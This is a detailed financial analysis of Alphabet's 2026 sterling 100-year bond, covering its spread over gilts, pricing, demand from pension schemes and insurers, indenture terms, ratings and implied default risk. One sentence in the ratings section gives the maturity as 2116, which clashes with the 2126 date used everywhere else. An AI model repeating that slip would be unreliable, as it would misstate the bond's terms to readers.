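The low coupon matters too. Low-coupon gilts have yielded less than others, although in principle a bond's price can adjust until its yield is in line with the rest, as the Financial Times' *Our kinky curve* explains. A gilt due in 2060 with a 4% coupon and one due in 2061 with a 0.5% coupon show the effect clearly. Until October 2021 their yields never differed by more than two basis points. Interest rates then rose, the price of the 2061 gilt collapsed, and the difference widened to 28 basis points by the time of the Financial Times article. It reached 70 by the end of March 2025, according to Burrows's *The Great British Borrow Off*. It later narrowed to about 40 as institutions sold the low-coupon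 gilt, according to Janus Henderson's *Falling short* (2025).

The price of the 2073 gilt collapsed in a similar way. The government sold £5.5 billion of it in June 2022 at 57.626, a yield of 2.636%, according to the UK Debt Management Office's *Syndicated re-opening of £5.5 billion of 1⅛% Treasury Gilt 2073* (2022). At the February 2026 yield of 4.850%, its price is about 31. A pension fund can therefore get a lot of interest-rate exposure for little cash. It would have to spend about £150 million on Alphabet's century bond to match the interest-rate sensitivity of £100 million spent on the 2073 gilt. Janus Henderson and Burrows both cite this cash saving as a reason institutions favour low-coupon gilts, and the Financial Times adds their greater convexity.

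Burrows explains why Britain hasn't sold more low-coupon gilts, even though they would let it borrow more cheaply. The official national debt counts bonds at the amount due at maturity, so raising £5 billion by selling the 2061 gilt at 28p in the pound would add about £17.5 billion to it, though yearly interest would be lower. The office prefers to sell bonds with coupons close to current yields, so old low-coupon gilts stay scarce.

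Tax is a weaker explanation for the 2073 gilt than for the 2061 one. British individuals pay income tax on gilt interest but no tax on capital gains from gilts, so a wealthy saver prefers a gilt that pays little interest and costs far less than the sum due at maturity. The Financial Times couldn't quantify how far such buyers had pushed yields down. *The mysterious case of Treasury 2061*, an article on the investing website Monevator, considers tax the main attraction of the 2061 gilt but sees the 2073 gilt as one for institutions, because its yield after tax is much lower. A larger share of the 2073 gilt's yield is taxable. At a price of £31, its 1.125% coupon gives a taxable income of 3.6% a year, three-quarters of the yield. The 2061 gilt cost about £25 when Monevator wrote about it and gave a taxable income of 2%, well under half of its yield.

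The 2073 gilt's low coupon also can't explain most of the gap between the 2073 and 2057 gilts, because the 2057 gilt has a low coupon too, at 1.75%. Alphabet's spread most likely looks so wide because very long gilts are in short supply and there is demand from pension funds that have to own them.

### Sixteen basis points for 68 more years

Comparing the century bond with Alphabet's own 2058 bond avoids the problem with gilts. Alphabet sold both in sterling on the same day, and the century bond yielded only about 16 basis points more. The coupons differ by 25 basis points, but this overstates the gap in yield because both coupons are rounded to an eighth of a percentage point and the 2058 bond's coupon is further below its yield. The 2058 bond's 5.875% coupon and annual yield of about 5.98% imply a price of roughly 98.5% of face value.

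The century bond's extra 16 basis points of yield over the 2058 bond understates the reward for lending beyond 2058, because it is an average over the bond's whole life and is weighted towards the near years, which make up most of the price. To estimate what lenders earn for the later years, suppose they discount the century bond's first 32 coupons at the 2058 bond's yield. The payments after 2058 must then account for the rest of the £99.732 price, which implies a return of about 7.2% a year for those later years.

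Buying the century bond is roughly equivalent to lending to Alphabet at 6% until 2058, with a commitment to lend at 7.2% for the following 68 years. Its price could fall to about £85 per £100 of face value by 2058 and its holder would still do as well as someone who had bought the 2058 bond, provided both reinvested their interest at 5.98%. This break-even price is sensitive to rounding, moving by almost a pound for each basis point on the 2058 yield. Investors evidently charged a higher rate for the distant years, though most of the increase isn't visible in the headline yield.

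The dollar sale the day before offers another comparison. MNI's *PIPELINE* (2026), from a market news service, lists the final spreads over US government bonds:

| Length of dollar bond | Spread, basis points |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 27 |
| 5 years | 43 |
| 7 years | 53 |
| 10 years | 63 |
| 20 years | 75 |
| 30 years | 83 |
| 40 years | 95 |

The spread rises at every step, but each extra year costs less at the long end. Going from seven to ten years added ten basis points, while going from 30 to 40 added 12. Compared with these spreads, 120 basis points for 100 years looks like a continuation of the curve, and 76 looks surprisingly low, below what Alphabet paid over government yields to borrow dollars for 30 years. Neither reading is conclusive, because the two markets have different benchmarks and different buyers. But the comparison shows why a spread quoted without the gilt it is measured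 against is a poor guide to how risky lenders thought it was to lend to Alphabet for a century.

### From first guidance to final terms

Banks open a sterling bond deal with "initial price thoughts", usually an approximate spread over the yield of a benchmark gilt, or a narrow range of spreads. They then give firmer guidance before setting the final spread. Banks and investors negotiate the spread rather than the yield because gilt yields move all day. Once the spread is final, the banks read the benchmark gilt's yield at an agreed time and use it to calculate the bond's coupon and price.

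A smaller sale shows how much the spread over gilts usually narrows while a bond is being sold. LondonMetric Property, a British property company, sold £250 million of four-year bonds in December 2025. MNI's *EU REAL ESTATE* records that the banks opened at 95 to 100 basis points over gilts and finished at 82, with more than £700 million of orders. The narrowing saved the borrower 13 to 18 basis points a year.

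The same tightening is worth far more on a century bond. One basis point on £1 billion is £100,000 a year for 100 years, which is worth about £1.6 million when discounted at the bond's yield. If the banks had tightened Alphabet's spread by as much as LondonMetric's, the saving would have been worth between £21 million and £29 million on the day of the sale.

Investors accept a narrower spread as long as they still expect the bond to be worth its price. If the banks leave the spread too wide, the price jumps when trading begins, and the borrower pays more interest than it needed to. Greg Venizelos, a strategist at the wealth manager St James's Place, told City AM soon after the sale that the century bond was not trading at a notable premium. The banks had therefore left little obvious profit for the first buyers, even though orders reached nine and a half times the amount on sale.

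Alphabet paid the banks an underwriting fee of 0.700% of the principal, or £7 million. The fee pays them for finding buyers and for the risk they take by agreeing to buy the bonds from Alphabet and resell them. Investors paid £997.3 million for the bond, and Alphabet received £990.3 million after the fee but before its other expenses.

The fee raises Alphabet's annual cost by only about four basis points, from 6.14% to just under 6.19%, because it is spread over a century. The same fee on a three-year bond would add about 25 basis points.

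## Who buys 100-year corporate debt?

When Alphabet sold its bond, RTÉ reported that most very long bonds go to life insurers, pension funds and endowments because these investors have obligations decades ahead. Accounts of who bought the century bond are mostly inferred from that pattern. The pattern fits insurers better than it fits British pension schemes, many of which are shrinking.

### Matching pensions with bonds

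A defined benefit pension scheme promises its members an income for life and needs enough assets today to pay for it. The amount it needs depends on yields. At a yield of 5%, £100 due in 30 years is worth £23.14 today. At 4%, it is worth £30.83. This fall of one percentage point makes the same £100 payment a third more expensive to fund.

A pension scheme can protect itself against falling yields by owning bonds that gain about as much value as its liabilities do. Suppose it owes pensions worth £1 billion today and owns £1 billion of bonds. The pensions have a duration of 18, so their value rises by roughly 18% when yields fall by one percentage point. The bonds have a duration of only 10, so their value rises by roughly 10%.

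| | Today | Yields fall one point | Yields rise one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds, duration 10 | £1,000 million | £1,100 million | £900 million |
| Pensions owed, duration 18 | £1,000 million | £1,180 million | £820 million |
| Surplus or shortfall | 0 | −£80 million | +£80 million |

The scheme starts fully funded, but a fall in yields leaves it £80 million short. To remove the risk, it has to raise the average duration of its assets to 18. It could do this by swapping about £533 million of its bonds for the gilt due in 2073, which had a duration of about 25 when Alphabet sold its bond. The century bond's duration is only 16.2, so even if the scheme put its entire £1 billion into it, the same fall in yields would leave the scheme about £18 million short. Schemes can also add duration with derivatives, or by borrowing against the gilts they own to buy more.

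Payment dates matter as well as duration. Rob Skelton, head of investment research at the consultancy First Actuarial, told Gerrard that the century bond "isn't a very good fit" for most schemes. Their youngest members are about 50 and no new ones are joining, so they will have nobody left to pay in 2126. He made an exception for schemes that still admit members, such as those of local authorities.

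In money terms the mismatch is smaller than it sounds, because the first 50 years of interest make up about 95% of the bond's price. But a closed pension scheme will probably need to sell the bond long before those 50 years are up. If it sold after 20 years, about 30% of the value it had paid for would have to come from the resale price, which would depend on interest rates and Alphabet's reputation in 2046.

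Barry Jones of Isio found Alphabet's shorter sterling bonds "more interesting", partly because their risk is easier to judge. He thought the century bond's high coupon might appeal to some pension schemes as a source of income, but he expected few to rush to buy it, since most buy bonds to keep.

The bond can affect pension schemes that never buy it. Employers calculate the pension liabilities in their annual accounts using a discount rate based on yields on high-quality company bonds. Tim Marklew of LCP thought the century bond had raised that rate and lowered the reported liabilities, though not by much.

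### Why insurers like company bonds

British life insurers owe similar payments on annuities, which are policies that pay an income for life. The matching adjustment, part of their Solvency UK capital rules, gives them a reason to hold company bonds that doesn't apply to pension schemes.

A British insurer normally has to value its annuities by discounting them at a risk-free rate. With permission from its regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), it can add to that rate part of the extra yield, or spread, on the bonds that back the annuities. In *Solvency II* (2026), the PRA explains that part of a bond's spread compensates its owner for the risk of having to sell at a bad time. An insurer doesn't face that risk if it holds its bonds to maturity and they pay out when its annuities fall due, so it can expect to earn that part of the spread.

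The rest of the spread covers risks the insurer keeps, mainly defaults and downgrades. The regulator calls this part the fundamental spread and, for company bonds, sets it at no less than 35% of the average spread over 30 years on similar bonds. The matching adjustment is the total spread minus the fundamental spread.

For example, suppose an insurer owes £10 million a year for 30 years and the bonds it holds yield 6%. If the risk-free rate is 5% and the fundamental spread is 0.4 percentage points, the matching adjustment is 0.6 points.

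| Discount rate | Value of the annuities |
|---|---|
| 5.0%, the risk-free rate | £153.7 million |
| 5.6%, with the matching adjustment | £143.7 million |

The insurer's liabilities fall by £10 million on the day it gets permission, and its capital rises by the same amount before tax. Gilts offer far less of this benefit because their spreads are much smaller. Annuity insurers therefore have a reason that pension schemes lack to choose a long Alphabet bond over a long gilt.

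The rules also favour sterling. The insurer's assets must produce cash flows that match its annuity payments in the same currency, and a dollar bond can do that only with a currency hedge. The PRA thinks hedges that the insurer must renew every few months are unlikely to qualify, because the insurer cannot lock in the cost of later renewals. It is more open to long-term currency swaps, but those add expense and another party that could default. Alphabet's sterling bonds need no currency hedge, so they are easier for British insurers to use than the dollar bonds it sold the day before.

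### Does Alphabet's bond qualify?

The regulator sets conditions, and each insurer has to show that its portfolio meets them. Because the regulator keeps no list of approved assets, whether the century bond qualifies has to be inferred from its terms.

Most of the conditions are easy to meet. The bond pays fixed amounts on fixed dates and has high credit ratings (Aa2 from Moody's and AA+ from S&P). The harder condition is that the issuer must not be free to change the payments, because Alphabet kept the right to repay early.

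The PRA accepts such a right if the insurer would receive enough compensation to replace the payments with equivalent ones from a borrower at least as creditworthy. Alphabet's make-whole clause follows this principle by valuing the remaining payments at a gilt yield plus a fixed margin. A lower rate means a larger payout. If the margin were 20 basis points, for example, an insurer would be fully compensated as long as it could find a comparable bond with a spread of at least 20 basis points. The PRA expects insurers to check the effect of spreads falling back to their historical lows, and to set a maximum margin beyond which they stop treating a bond's payments as fixed.

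A 100-year bond complicates the test because the calculation needs a gilt of similar length, and none matures after 2073. Using the 2073 gilt currently favours the holder because its yield is unusually low. The insurer would also struggle to buy another century bond with the money. However, the PRA doesn't require a closely matching replacement if the compensation is sufficient in some other way, such as being enough to buy a corporate bond with the same or a higher rating.

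Alphabet's other two rights to repay early are less of an obstacle. It can repay at par in the last months before maturity, which affects only the timing of a payment that insurers don't need for any current annuity. It can also repay at par if a change in US tax law forces it to pay holders extra. The PRA describes tax clauses like this as typical of company bonds and less likely to disqualify them, because the trigger is outside the issuer's control. Insurers still have to consider the risk, since a holder repaid at par would lose money if the bond was trading well above par.

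The century bond therefore probably qualifies, but an insurer may not be able to use all of it. If the insurer's last annuity payment is due in 50 years, the bond's later payments won't match any annuity payments, yet the insurer must still put the bond's full market value into the matching portfolio. At the issue price, about £5 in every £100 would pay for interest and principal due after the annuities end.

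### Pensions on the move

Insurers also need more long bonds when they take over pensions from employers. In a buy-in, a pension scheme pays an insurer a single premium, and the insurer pays the scheme enough each month to cover some or all of its pensions. In a buyout, the insurer takes over the scheme's obligations and pays its members directly, and the scheme can then close.

The premium depends on how the insurer values the pensions. In the example above, the matching adjustment reduced that value from £153.7 million to £143.7 million, and an insurer competing for the business could pass on part of the difference through a lower premium. Skelton told Gerrard that higher yields on company bonds could make a buyout cheaper, but he called Alphabet's effect on yields "marginal".

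A pension scheme preparing for a buyout often holds mostly gilts. The insurer that takes over owes the same payments to the same pensioners, but it has a reason to replace many of the gilts with company bonds, and it needs bonds that last as long as the pensions do. GlobalCapital noted that the sterling market is short of long company debt, so a £1 billion issue from a highly rated borrower was useful to insurers even if 100 years was longer than they needed.

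### Fewer long gilts, and fewer schemes that want them

The government has also been selling fewer long gilts, which the UK Debt Management Office defines as conventional gilts with more than 15 years to run. The research firm CreditSights argued that this made Alphabet's century bond useful to investors who need long-dated sterling assets.

In March 2025, Zawya carried a Reuters report that long gilts would make up 13% of the coming year's gilt sales, down from nearly 20% and the lowest share since 1990. The UK Debt Management Office then cut its planned long-gilt sales twice more before Alphabet's sale. The table combines figures from the office's *DMO Annual Review 2025-26* (2026) and *Revision to the DMO Financing Remit 2026-27* (2026). The financial year runs from April to March.

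| | Long gilts | All gilts | Long share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-26, plan of March 2025 | £40.2 billion | £299.2 billion | 13.4% |
| 2025-26, plan of April 2025 | £29.8 billion | £299.1 billion | 10.0% |
| 2025-26, plan of November 2025 | £28.7 billion | £303.7 billion | 9.5% |
| 2025-26, actual sales | £32.7 billion | £303.9 billion | 10.8% |
| 2026-27, plan of April 2026 | £22.4 billion | £246.2 billion | 9.1% |

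The office sold more long gilts in 2025-26 than it had planned in November, partly because it leaves some of each year's sales unallocated until it sees what investors want. That reserve is £29.8 billion for 2026-27, so the share of long gilts could again end up higher than planned. The October 2026 Budget raised total planned sales to £250.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Gilt Yields Fall More Than Peers After Budget, Deutsche Bank Says* (2026).

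Even these figures overstate the supply of debt much longer than 15 years. About £16.6 billion of the £32.7 billion came from two sales of a gilt due in 2041, which had just over 15 years to run. That leaves at most £16.1 billion, or about 5% of the year's gilt sales, for everything longer. The Bank of England, which is selling gilts it bought in earlier years, added little to the supply of long gilts because it sold mainly short and medium maturities.

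The UK Debt Management Office (DMO) cut its sales of long gilts largely because demand was falling, so the cuts do not show that investors were short of long bonds. Stapleton reported in *Investors say DMO should cut long-dated gilt issuance as pension fund demand wanes* that dealers and investors were already asking for fewer long gilts in January 2024. At a roundtable published by GlobalCapital (2026), the DMO said market feedback had pointed to lower "structural demand" for long gilts in 2025-26 and arguably in later years. HM Treasury's *Debt Management Report 2026-27* (2026) set out a further cut, which the government again linked to weaker demand from pension schemes, according to Stapleton's *Planned issuance of long-dated and index-linked gilts falls as DB demand drops*.

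Prices and trading fit that explanation. Turnover in long conventional gilts fell by 7.9% in 2025-26, while turnover in the whole gilt market rose by 7.7%. The Debt Management Office's estimates also suggest that the longest gilts lost some of their scarcity value. At the end of March 2025, a 50-year gilt priced at par would have yielded 0.33 percentage points less than a 30-year one. A year later the gap was 0.22 points, even though the office had sold far fewer long gilts than it first planned. The main evidence against the explanation comes from auctions. Bids for long gilts averaged 3.27 times the amount on sale, up from 3.16 times the year before, but a high ratio is easier to reach when fewer gilts are on sale.

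Insurers are the most likely buyers to fill the gap left by pension schemes, because they take over many of the schemes' obligations, but they can't fill all of it. The members whose pensions they take on are ageing, so these liabilities get shorter every year, and the matching adjustment encourages insurers to buy company debt instead of gilts. This combination hurts the government as a borrower and helps Alphabet. The £1 billion bond was also easy to absorb, since it equalled only about 3% of the long gilts sold that year.

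Demand for century bonds looks thin. Bloomberg columnist Marcus Ashworth pointed out in Advisor Perspectives (2026) that the British government doesn't sell 100-year gilts because pension funds and life insurers don't want them consistently enough to support regular trading. But a company selling a single issue needs far fewer buyers than a government trying to establish a market.

### Index funds and convexity buyers

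Some of the buyers are funds that track an index of sterling corporate bonds. These funds generally buy each bond in proportion to its size, whatever their managers think of it. Alphabet's February sale made it the fifth-largest investment-grade corporate issuer in the sterling market, according to Gerrard, so these funds needed a substantial holding.

The effect is greatest in funds that own only bonds with more than 15 years to maturity. Alphabet's 2058 and 2126 bonds total £2.25 billion. Marklew warned that Alphabet could make up enough of such a fund for a fall in its bonds to distort the results for the whole long-dated market. A pension scheme that turned down the century bond might still own some of it through an index-tracking fund.

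Other investors pair ultra-long debt with ten-year bonds to get convexity, an arrangement Ashworth called a barbell. Comparing the barbell with Alphabet's 2058 bond shows what these investors gain and what they give up, assuming the ten-year bond is a gilt priced at par and yielding 4.9%.

| | Duration | Convexity | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's 2058 bond | 14.2 | 315 | 5.98% |
| About 75% century bond, 25% ten-year gilt | 14.2 | 410 | 5.84% |

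The barbell has the same duration as the 2058 bond and almost a third more convexity, but it yields about 0.14 percentage points less a year. If all yields moved by one percentage point in either direction, the extra convexity would be worth about 0.5% of the portfolio. The barbell does better if yields move by more than about half a point in a year; otherwise the 2058 bond does. The barbell is also safer in one respect, because a quarter of it is in gilts.

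A hedge fund could make the same trade, probably with borrowed money. But the commentary on Alphabet's sale gives little sign that hedge funds were important buyers, and banks may pass them over when they suspect they will resell quickly.

### Who actually holds it?

Alphabet's register of bondholders lists only the depositary for the two clearing systems, or its nominee, so it doesn't show who the investors are. Individual funds often publish their holdings, but those reports would cover only part of the bond issue.

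Bankers, analysts and journalists have only inferred who bought the bond. Ashworth thought the buyers were probably reinsurers, which insure other insurers, or final-salary pension funds. He guessed that reinsurers might have asked for the bond in advance, because such assets reduce the capital they need under the EU's Solvency II rules. That is plausible for a reinsurer based in the EU, but British insurers now follow Britain's own version of the rules.

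Greg Venizelos of St James's Place told City AM that bonds this long typically attract insurers, pension funds and others that need predictable payments over very long periods. Nuwan Goonetilleke, head of capital markets at Phoenix Group, told the paper that 100 years went beyond "any realistic forecasting horizon" and that he expected other hyperscalers to copy the sale. Phoenix is a large British life insurer and so a natural candidate to buy the bond, but neither man said that his firm had done so.

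Ashworth also expected the banks to sell most of the issue to long-term holders, and the bond to trade little afterwards. "Long-term" here means decades at most. GlobalCapital doubted that all the buyers believed Alphabet would still exist in 100 years, and argued that buyers only had to believe they could sell the bond to someone who believed it would.

A buyer's return over any ordinary holding period depends far more on the resale price than on the repayment in 2126. The table shows the annual return for someone who buys at the issue price and sells after ten years.

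| Bond's yield after ten years | Resale price | Annual return |
|---|---|---|
| One point lower | £118.9 | 7.5% |
| Unchanged | £99.7 | 6.1% |
| One point higher | £85.8 | 5.0% |

Interest reduces the loss in the worst of these cases. By the seventeenth payment, in 2043, an investor will have collected more in interest than the bond cost, though the present value of those payments is only about 64% of the price. As Ashworth noted, holders of Austria's 0.85% bond due in 2120 lack this protection, because a century of interest adds up to less than the principal.

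Some buyers of century bonds have a much shorter horizon than ten years. GlobalCapital recalled a senior banker's complaint, made when Austria sold its first 100-year bond in 2017, that investors were hoping for a quick rise in the price and knew they wouldn't be around for the consequences. Insurers that use the matching adjustment, by contrast, are supposed to hold their bonds to maturity and replace them only when the payments they expect to make or receive have changed materially. But everyone now drawing an annuity will have died long before 2126, so even an insurer will need either new customers or a buyer for the bond before it matures.

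## What protects someone who lends for a century?

Holders of the century bond rely on an indenture, the contract that Alphabet signed in 2016 with a trustee, The Bank of New York Mellon Trust Company. The same indenture covers all five sterling tranches, so someone who lent until 2126 got essentially the same protection as someone who lent until 2029. It requires little of Alphabet beyond paying interest and principal on time.

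The bond is senior and unsecured, so it ranks equally with Alphabet's other ordinary debt and no specific assets back it. If Alphabet pledges assets to another lender, that lender has first claim on them. Alphabet Inc. had no secured debt of its own at the end of 2025, but the indenture doesn't limit how much it can take on.

### Google doesn't owe the money

Alphabet Inc. is a holding company, and Google and other subsidiaries run most of the business. None of them has guaranteed the bond or is obliged to send Alphabet the money to pay it. The bond is therefore structurally subordinated to the subsidiaries' own debts. If Google failed, its suppliers, landlords and lenders would have first claim on its assets, and anything left would go to Alphabet as the shareholder, where bondholders could claim it.

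Suppose Google's assets fall to $100 billion, Google owes $40 billion to its own creditors, and Alphabet owes bondholders $120 billion and owns nothing except Google. Google's creditors get their $40 billion in full. The other $60 billion goes to Alphabet, so its bondholders recover 50 cents on the dollar. If Google had guaranteed the bonds, all the creditors would share the $100 billion in proportion to what they were owed, and each would recover 62.5 cents on the dollar.

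The bond's ranking behind subsidiaries' debts made little difference when Alphabet sold it. Alphabet reported that, at the end of 2025, Google and certain other subsidiaries had no long-term debt and about $2.5 billion of finance leases, which work much like loans. But Alphabet had also signed leases, mainly for data centres, that had not yet begun and so weren't on its balance sheet. Future payments on these leases total $58.475 billion, about a quarter more than all of Alphabet's long-term debt at the time. Alphabet disclosed the leases in its warning about subsidiaries' debts, and some will become finance leases.

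Other technology companies have made much larger commitments. Moody's Ratings (2026) counted $662 billion of leases that hyperscalers had signed but not begun, equal to 113% of their adjusted debt. Alphabet's share was about 9%. Moody's includes leases in its measure of debt and treats the rent as interest, so a lender who counts only a hyperscaler's bonds will underestimate how much the company owes.

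### What Alphabet is free to do

The indenture, or bond contract, has hardly any covenants, which are promises that limit what the borrower may do. Alphabet doesn't have to keep its debt below some multiple of its earnings or hold a minimum amount of cash. It and its subsidiaries can borrow without limit, and the subsidiaries' new lenders would rank ahead of the bondholders. Alphabet can also spend whatever it likes on dividends and share buybacks.

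Alphabet has used its freedom to borrow without the century bondholders' permission. By late October 2026, it had issued $45 billion of dollar notes and $35.8 billion in other currencies that year, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026).

Loose terms are normal for highly rated companies, but Alphabet's bonds are unusual in giving holders no protection if control of the company changes. Anthony Canales of the research firm Covenant Review said in Reuters' *Alphabet bonds' lack of guardrails highlights investor confidence* (2026) that most investment-grade bonds include this protection. Typically, holders can sell their bonds back at slightly above par if a takeover pushes the company's rating down to junk. Oracle's $25 billion sale in February 2026 and Meta's $30 billion sale the previous October also lacked such a clause. Canales thought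 investors accepted this because they saw little risk of needing the protection at companies so large.

That is reasonable for a three-year loan. At present nobody can take over Alphabet against the wishes of its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who own most of its Class B shares. Each Class B share has ten votes, which gives the class about 60% of the total. But a Class B share becomes an ordinary one-vote share when its owner dies, or nine months after the death if one founder has passed his votes to the other. This barrier to a takeover should therefore disappear decades before the bond matures in 2126.

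Under the indenture, if another company absorbs Alphabet, the successor must be an American corporation and take on the bond. The same applies to a company that takes over substantially all of Alphabet's assets, unless it buys them for cash. After a cash sale, Alphabet would still owe the debt but could pay the proceeds out to shareholders. Bondholders would then have to rely on general insolvency law, which lets creditors challenge payouts that leave a company unable to pay its debts. Alphabet could also spin off a single business, such as YouTube, to its shareholders as a separate company that owed the bondholders nothing.

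Julia Khandoshko, who runs the broker Mind Money, told Reuters that light covenants also cause problems when bonds are resold, because the next buyer has fewer rules to rely on and prices depend more on investors' mood. This matters more for a century bond than for shorter bonds, since almost every holder will need to sell before it matures.

Stronger covenants would have been hard to write for a century. A debt limit that looks sensible for an advertising and cloud company in 2026 might be meaningless for whatever Alphabet is in 2080. Holders of a majority of the bond can also waive most covenants, so even a strict limit might not have lasted. But a breach would have given lenders a chance to renegotiate while Alphabet could still pay.

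### What happens if Alphabet doesn't pay?

Alphabet is in default if it pays interest more than 30 days late, fails to repay principal when due, goes bankrupt, or breaks another promise in the indenture and doesn't fix the breach within 90 days of written notice. The standard list of defaults doesn't include a missed payment on a different Alphabet bond, so that bond's holders might be able to act before the century bondholders can.

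After most defaults, the trustee or the holders of 25% of the bond can demand immediate repayment of all the principal. In a bankruptcy, the principal becomes due automatically. Any holder can sue for an overdue payment. A majority can't reduce the interest, postpone the maturity or change the currency without the consent of every holder affected.

Immediate repayment in a default is worth a lot on a 100-year bond. The promise of £100 in 2126 was worth only 26p when the bond was sold, but a default turns it into a claim for the full £100 now. If the bond had already fallen to £60 and holders recovered 40% of principal, someone who had bought at £60 would lose a third of their money, compared with 60% for someone who had paid £100.

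Alphabet ruled out a sinking fund, which would have obliged it to set money aside or retire part of the debt each year. This matters little, because the final repayment is so small in today's money.

### The price of repaying early

If Alphabet repays the bond before August 2125, it must pay par or the make-whole price, whichever is higher, plus accrued interest. The make-whole price is the value of the remaining payments, discounted at the term sheet's rate of the gilt yield plus 20 basis points. In the bond's last six months, the price is par.

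If Alphabet had cancelled the bond on the day of the sale, the gilt yield would have been 4.909%, expressed as an annual rate, and the discount rate 5.109%. At that rate, the remaining payments would have been worth £119.75 per £100 of principal. Alphabet had sold the bond for £99.73, so cancelling it would have cost about £20 more than the company had received.

The table shows the price with 100 years left at other gilt yields, next to the bond's market value if it yielded 1.2 percentage points more than the gilt.

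| Gilt yield | Alphabet must pay | Market value |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | £187.5 | £145.1 |
| 5% | £117.7 | £98.8 |
| 7% | £100.0 | £74.7 |

In every row the holder gets more than the bond is worth. The formula would pay holders less than that only if the bond's spread had fallen below 20 basis points, a smaller spread than Alphabet paid on its three-year dollar bonds. This term protects lenders more completely than any other in the contract.

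Alphabet's right to repay at par after a change in US tax law is much less generous to holders. Alphabet could give as little as ten days' notice, and in the first row of the table, repayment at par would cost holders about £45 for every £100 of principal.

### What if there is no sterling?

The contract lets Alphabet pay in dollars if exchange controls or other events outside its control stop it from getting sterling, or if public institutions in the international banking community stop using sterling to settle transactions. Alphabet must return to sterling if the currency becomes available again. Paying in dollars under this clause doesn't count as a default.

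Alphabet would convert each payment at the rate set by the US Federal Reserve two business days earlier. If the Fed had set none, it would use the latest rate published in *The Wall Street Journal*. This works only if the Fed or the newspaper still publishes a rate. If the pound had fallen from $1.40 to $0.70 before the switch, holders would get half as many dollars.

The clause therefore keeps payments coming but doesn't protect their value. Sterling is most likely to become unavailable in a crisis, when its exchange rate would probably be poor or out of date. A British insurer would then receive dollars while still owing its customers pounds or a replacement currency.

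Holders who sue face a similar problem, because New York law governs the bond even though its natural buyers were British institutions. A New York state court would give judgment in sterling and convert it to dollars at the rate on the day it entered the judgment. Holders would bear the exchange-rate risk until then, which could be a long time.

### What the ratings cover

At the time of the sale, Moody's rated Alphabet Aa2, its third-highest grade, and S&P rated it AA+, its second-highest. The ratings are one step apart, though Fintool, a financial research site, calls them equivalent.

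In *Alphabet Inc.'s Proposed Senior Unsecured Notes Rated 'AA+'* (2025), published for an earlier bond sale, S&P Global Ratings based its rating on Alphabet's strong position in search and video advertising, its growing cloud business, its operating record and its balance sheet. Alphabet then had $95.3 billion of cash and similar assets against $14 billion of debt. S&P would consider a downgrade if Alphabet's net debt, after S&P's adjustments, reached one year's EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). Alphabet could add more than $200 billion of net debt before reaching that level, and according to Fintool, S&P still gave the $200 billion figure around the time of the February 2026 sale.

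Alphabet's finances then weakened, but S&P kept the rating. By August 2026 Alphabet had reported its first quarter of negative cash flow since it went public in 2004, according to *AI*, a report on S&P's findings by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. S&P still saw a wide margin before a downgrade because of Alphabet's varied businesses and the cash from its operations. Alphabet had also raised money from shareholders, who rank behind every lender. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Inaugural A$5.5 Billion AUD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026) mentions $90 billion of share offerings in June.

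Other hyperscalers' credit ratings have fared worse. S&P cut Oracle to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, and in October it lowered the outlook on Meta's AA- rating to negative. IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026) reports that S&P thought Meta had fewer ways than its peers to earn money from its AI investments. Alphabet was still rated AA+ in early September, when Nangle's *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?* (2026) noted that it stood out for how much room it had within its rating.

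But Nangle also explains that much of this room depends on S&P's assumption that investment in AI will pay off, because the hyperscalers don't tell the agency what return they earn on it. In *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), S&P Global Ratings expects the six largest hyperscalers all to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and doesn't project a recovery until 2029. If the revenue arrives late, EBITDA will be lower than S&P expects while debt is rising, and both will reduce Alphabet's room.

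Even a correct forecast for 2029 would cover only the first three years of the bond. S&P's negative outlook on Meta concerns the chance of a downgrade over the next two years. In S&P's data, which begin in 1981, fewer than 1% of companies rated AA have defaulted within ten years. If Alphabet ran a 1% risk of default in each of the next ten decades, it would have about a 90% chance of reaching 2126 without defaulting.

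That is far too optimistic, because companies don't keep such ratings for a century. General Electric had S&P's top rating until 2009 and had fallen to BBB+ by 2018. The ten-year record covers companies that started the decade with a high rating, and nobody knows what rating Alphabet will have in 2036 or when the bond matures in 2116.

### How long do large companies last?

Google was incorporated in September 1998, so it was 27 years old when its parent promised to make payments for another 100 years. Few companies stay prominent for that long. The first Dow Jones Industrial Average, published in 1896, listed 12 leading American businesses, and all 12 have since left the index. General Electric was the last to leave, in 2018, and has since split into three companies.

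A company can leave an index without defaulting. Among the others on the list, Tennessee Coal, Iron and Railroad was bought by U.S. Steel in 1907, and American Tobacco was broken up in 1911 after the government won an antitrust case. A takeover by a strong company can be good for bondholders, since the buyer may be a safer borrower. A break-up is more worrying, because the business that owes the debt may lose its most profitable parts.

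Twelve companies are too few to give a survival rate, and they were chosen for their prominence, as Alphabet would be today. Still, they suggest that a leading company is unlikely to remain a leader for a century. Sometimes the decline ends in bankruptcy, as it did for the retailer J.C. Penney 23 years after it sold a 100-year bond.

### What default risk does the spread imply?

The bond's spread gives another estimate of the risk. Suppose investors want just enough extra yield over gilts to cover their expected losses. In that case:

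spread ≈ yearly probability of default × share of the money lost in a default

The share of the debt that lenders lose in a default is called loss given default. Analysts often assume it is 60% for senior unsecured bonds, with holders recovering the other 40%. The century bond's spread over the 2057 gilt was 76 basis points, or 0.76 percentage points. Dividing that by 0.6 gives a default probability of about 1.3% a year. At that rate, the chance of no default in 100 years is (1 − 0.0127)^100, or 28%. The spread over the 2073 gilt was 120 basis points, which implies a default probability of 2% a year and a 13% chance of no default in 100 years.

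The spread compensates investors for more than the risk of default, so the calculation doesn't show that they thought Alphabet would most likely default before repaying the bond, even though it implies this if taken literally. Among other things, the spread also compensates them for illiquidity, the difficulty of selling quickly at a fair price. Alphabet warned that an active market for the notes might never develop and that lenders might not readily accept them as collateral. Gilts have neither problem, so a buyer would want some extra yield even if Alphabet could never default.

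Investors also want to be paid for uncertainty, because nobody can measure the default risk of a technology company in 2090. And companies tend to default in recessions, when investors' other assets are losing value too, so a bond that loses 1% a year to defaults on average has to offer more than 1% in extra yield.

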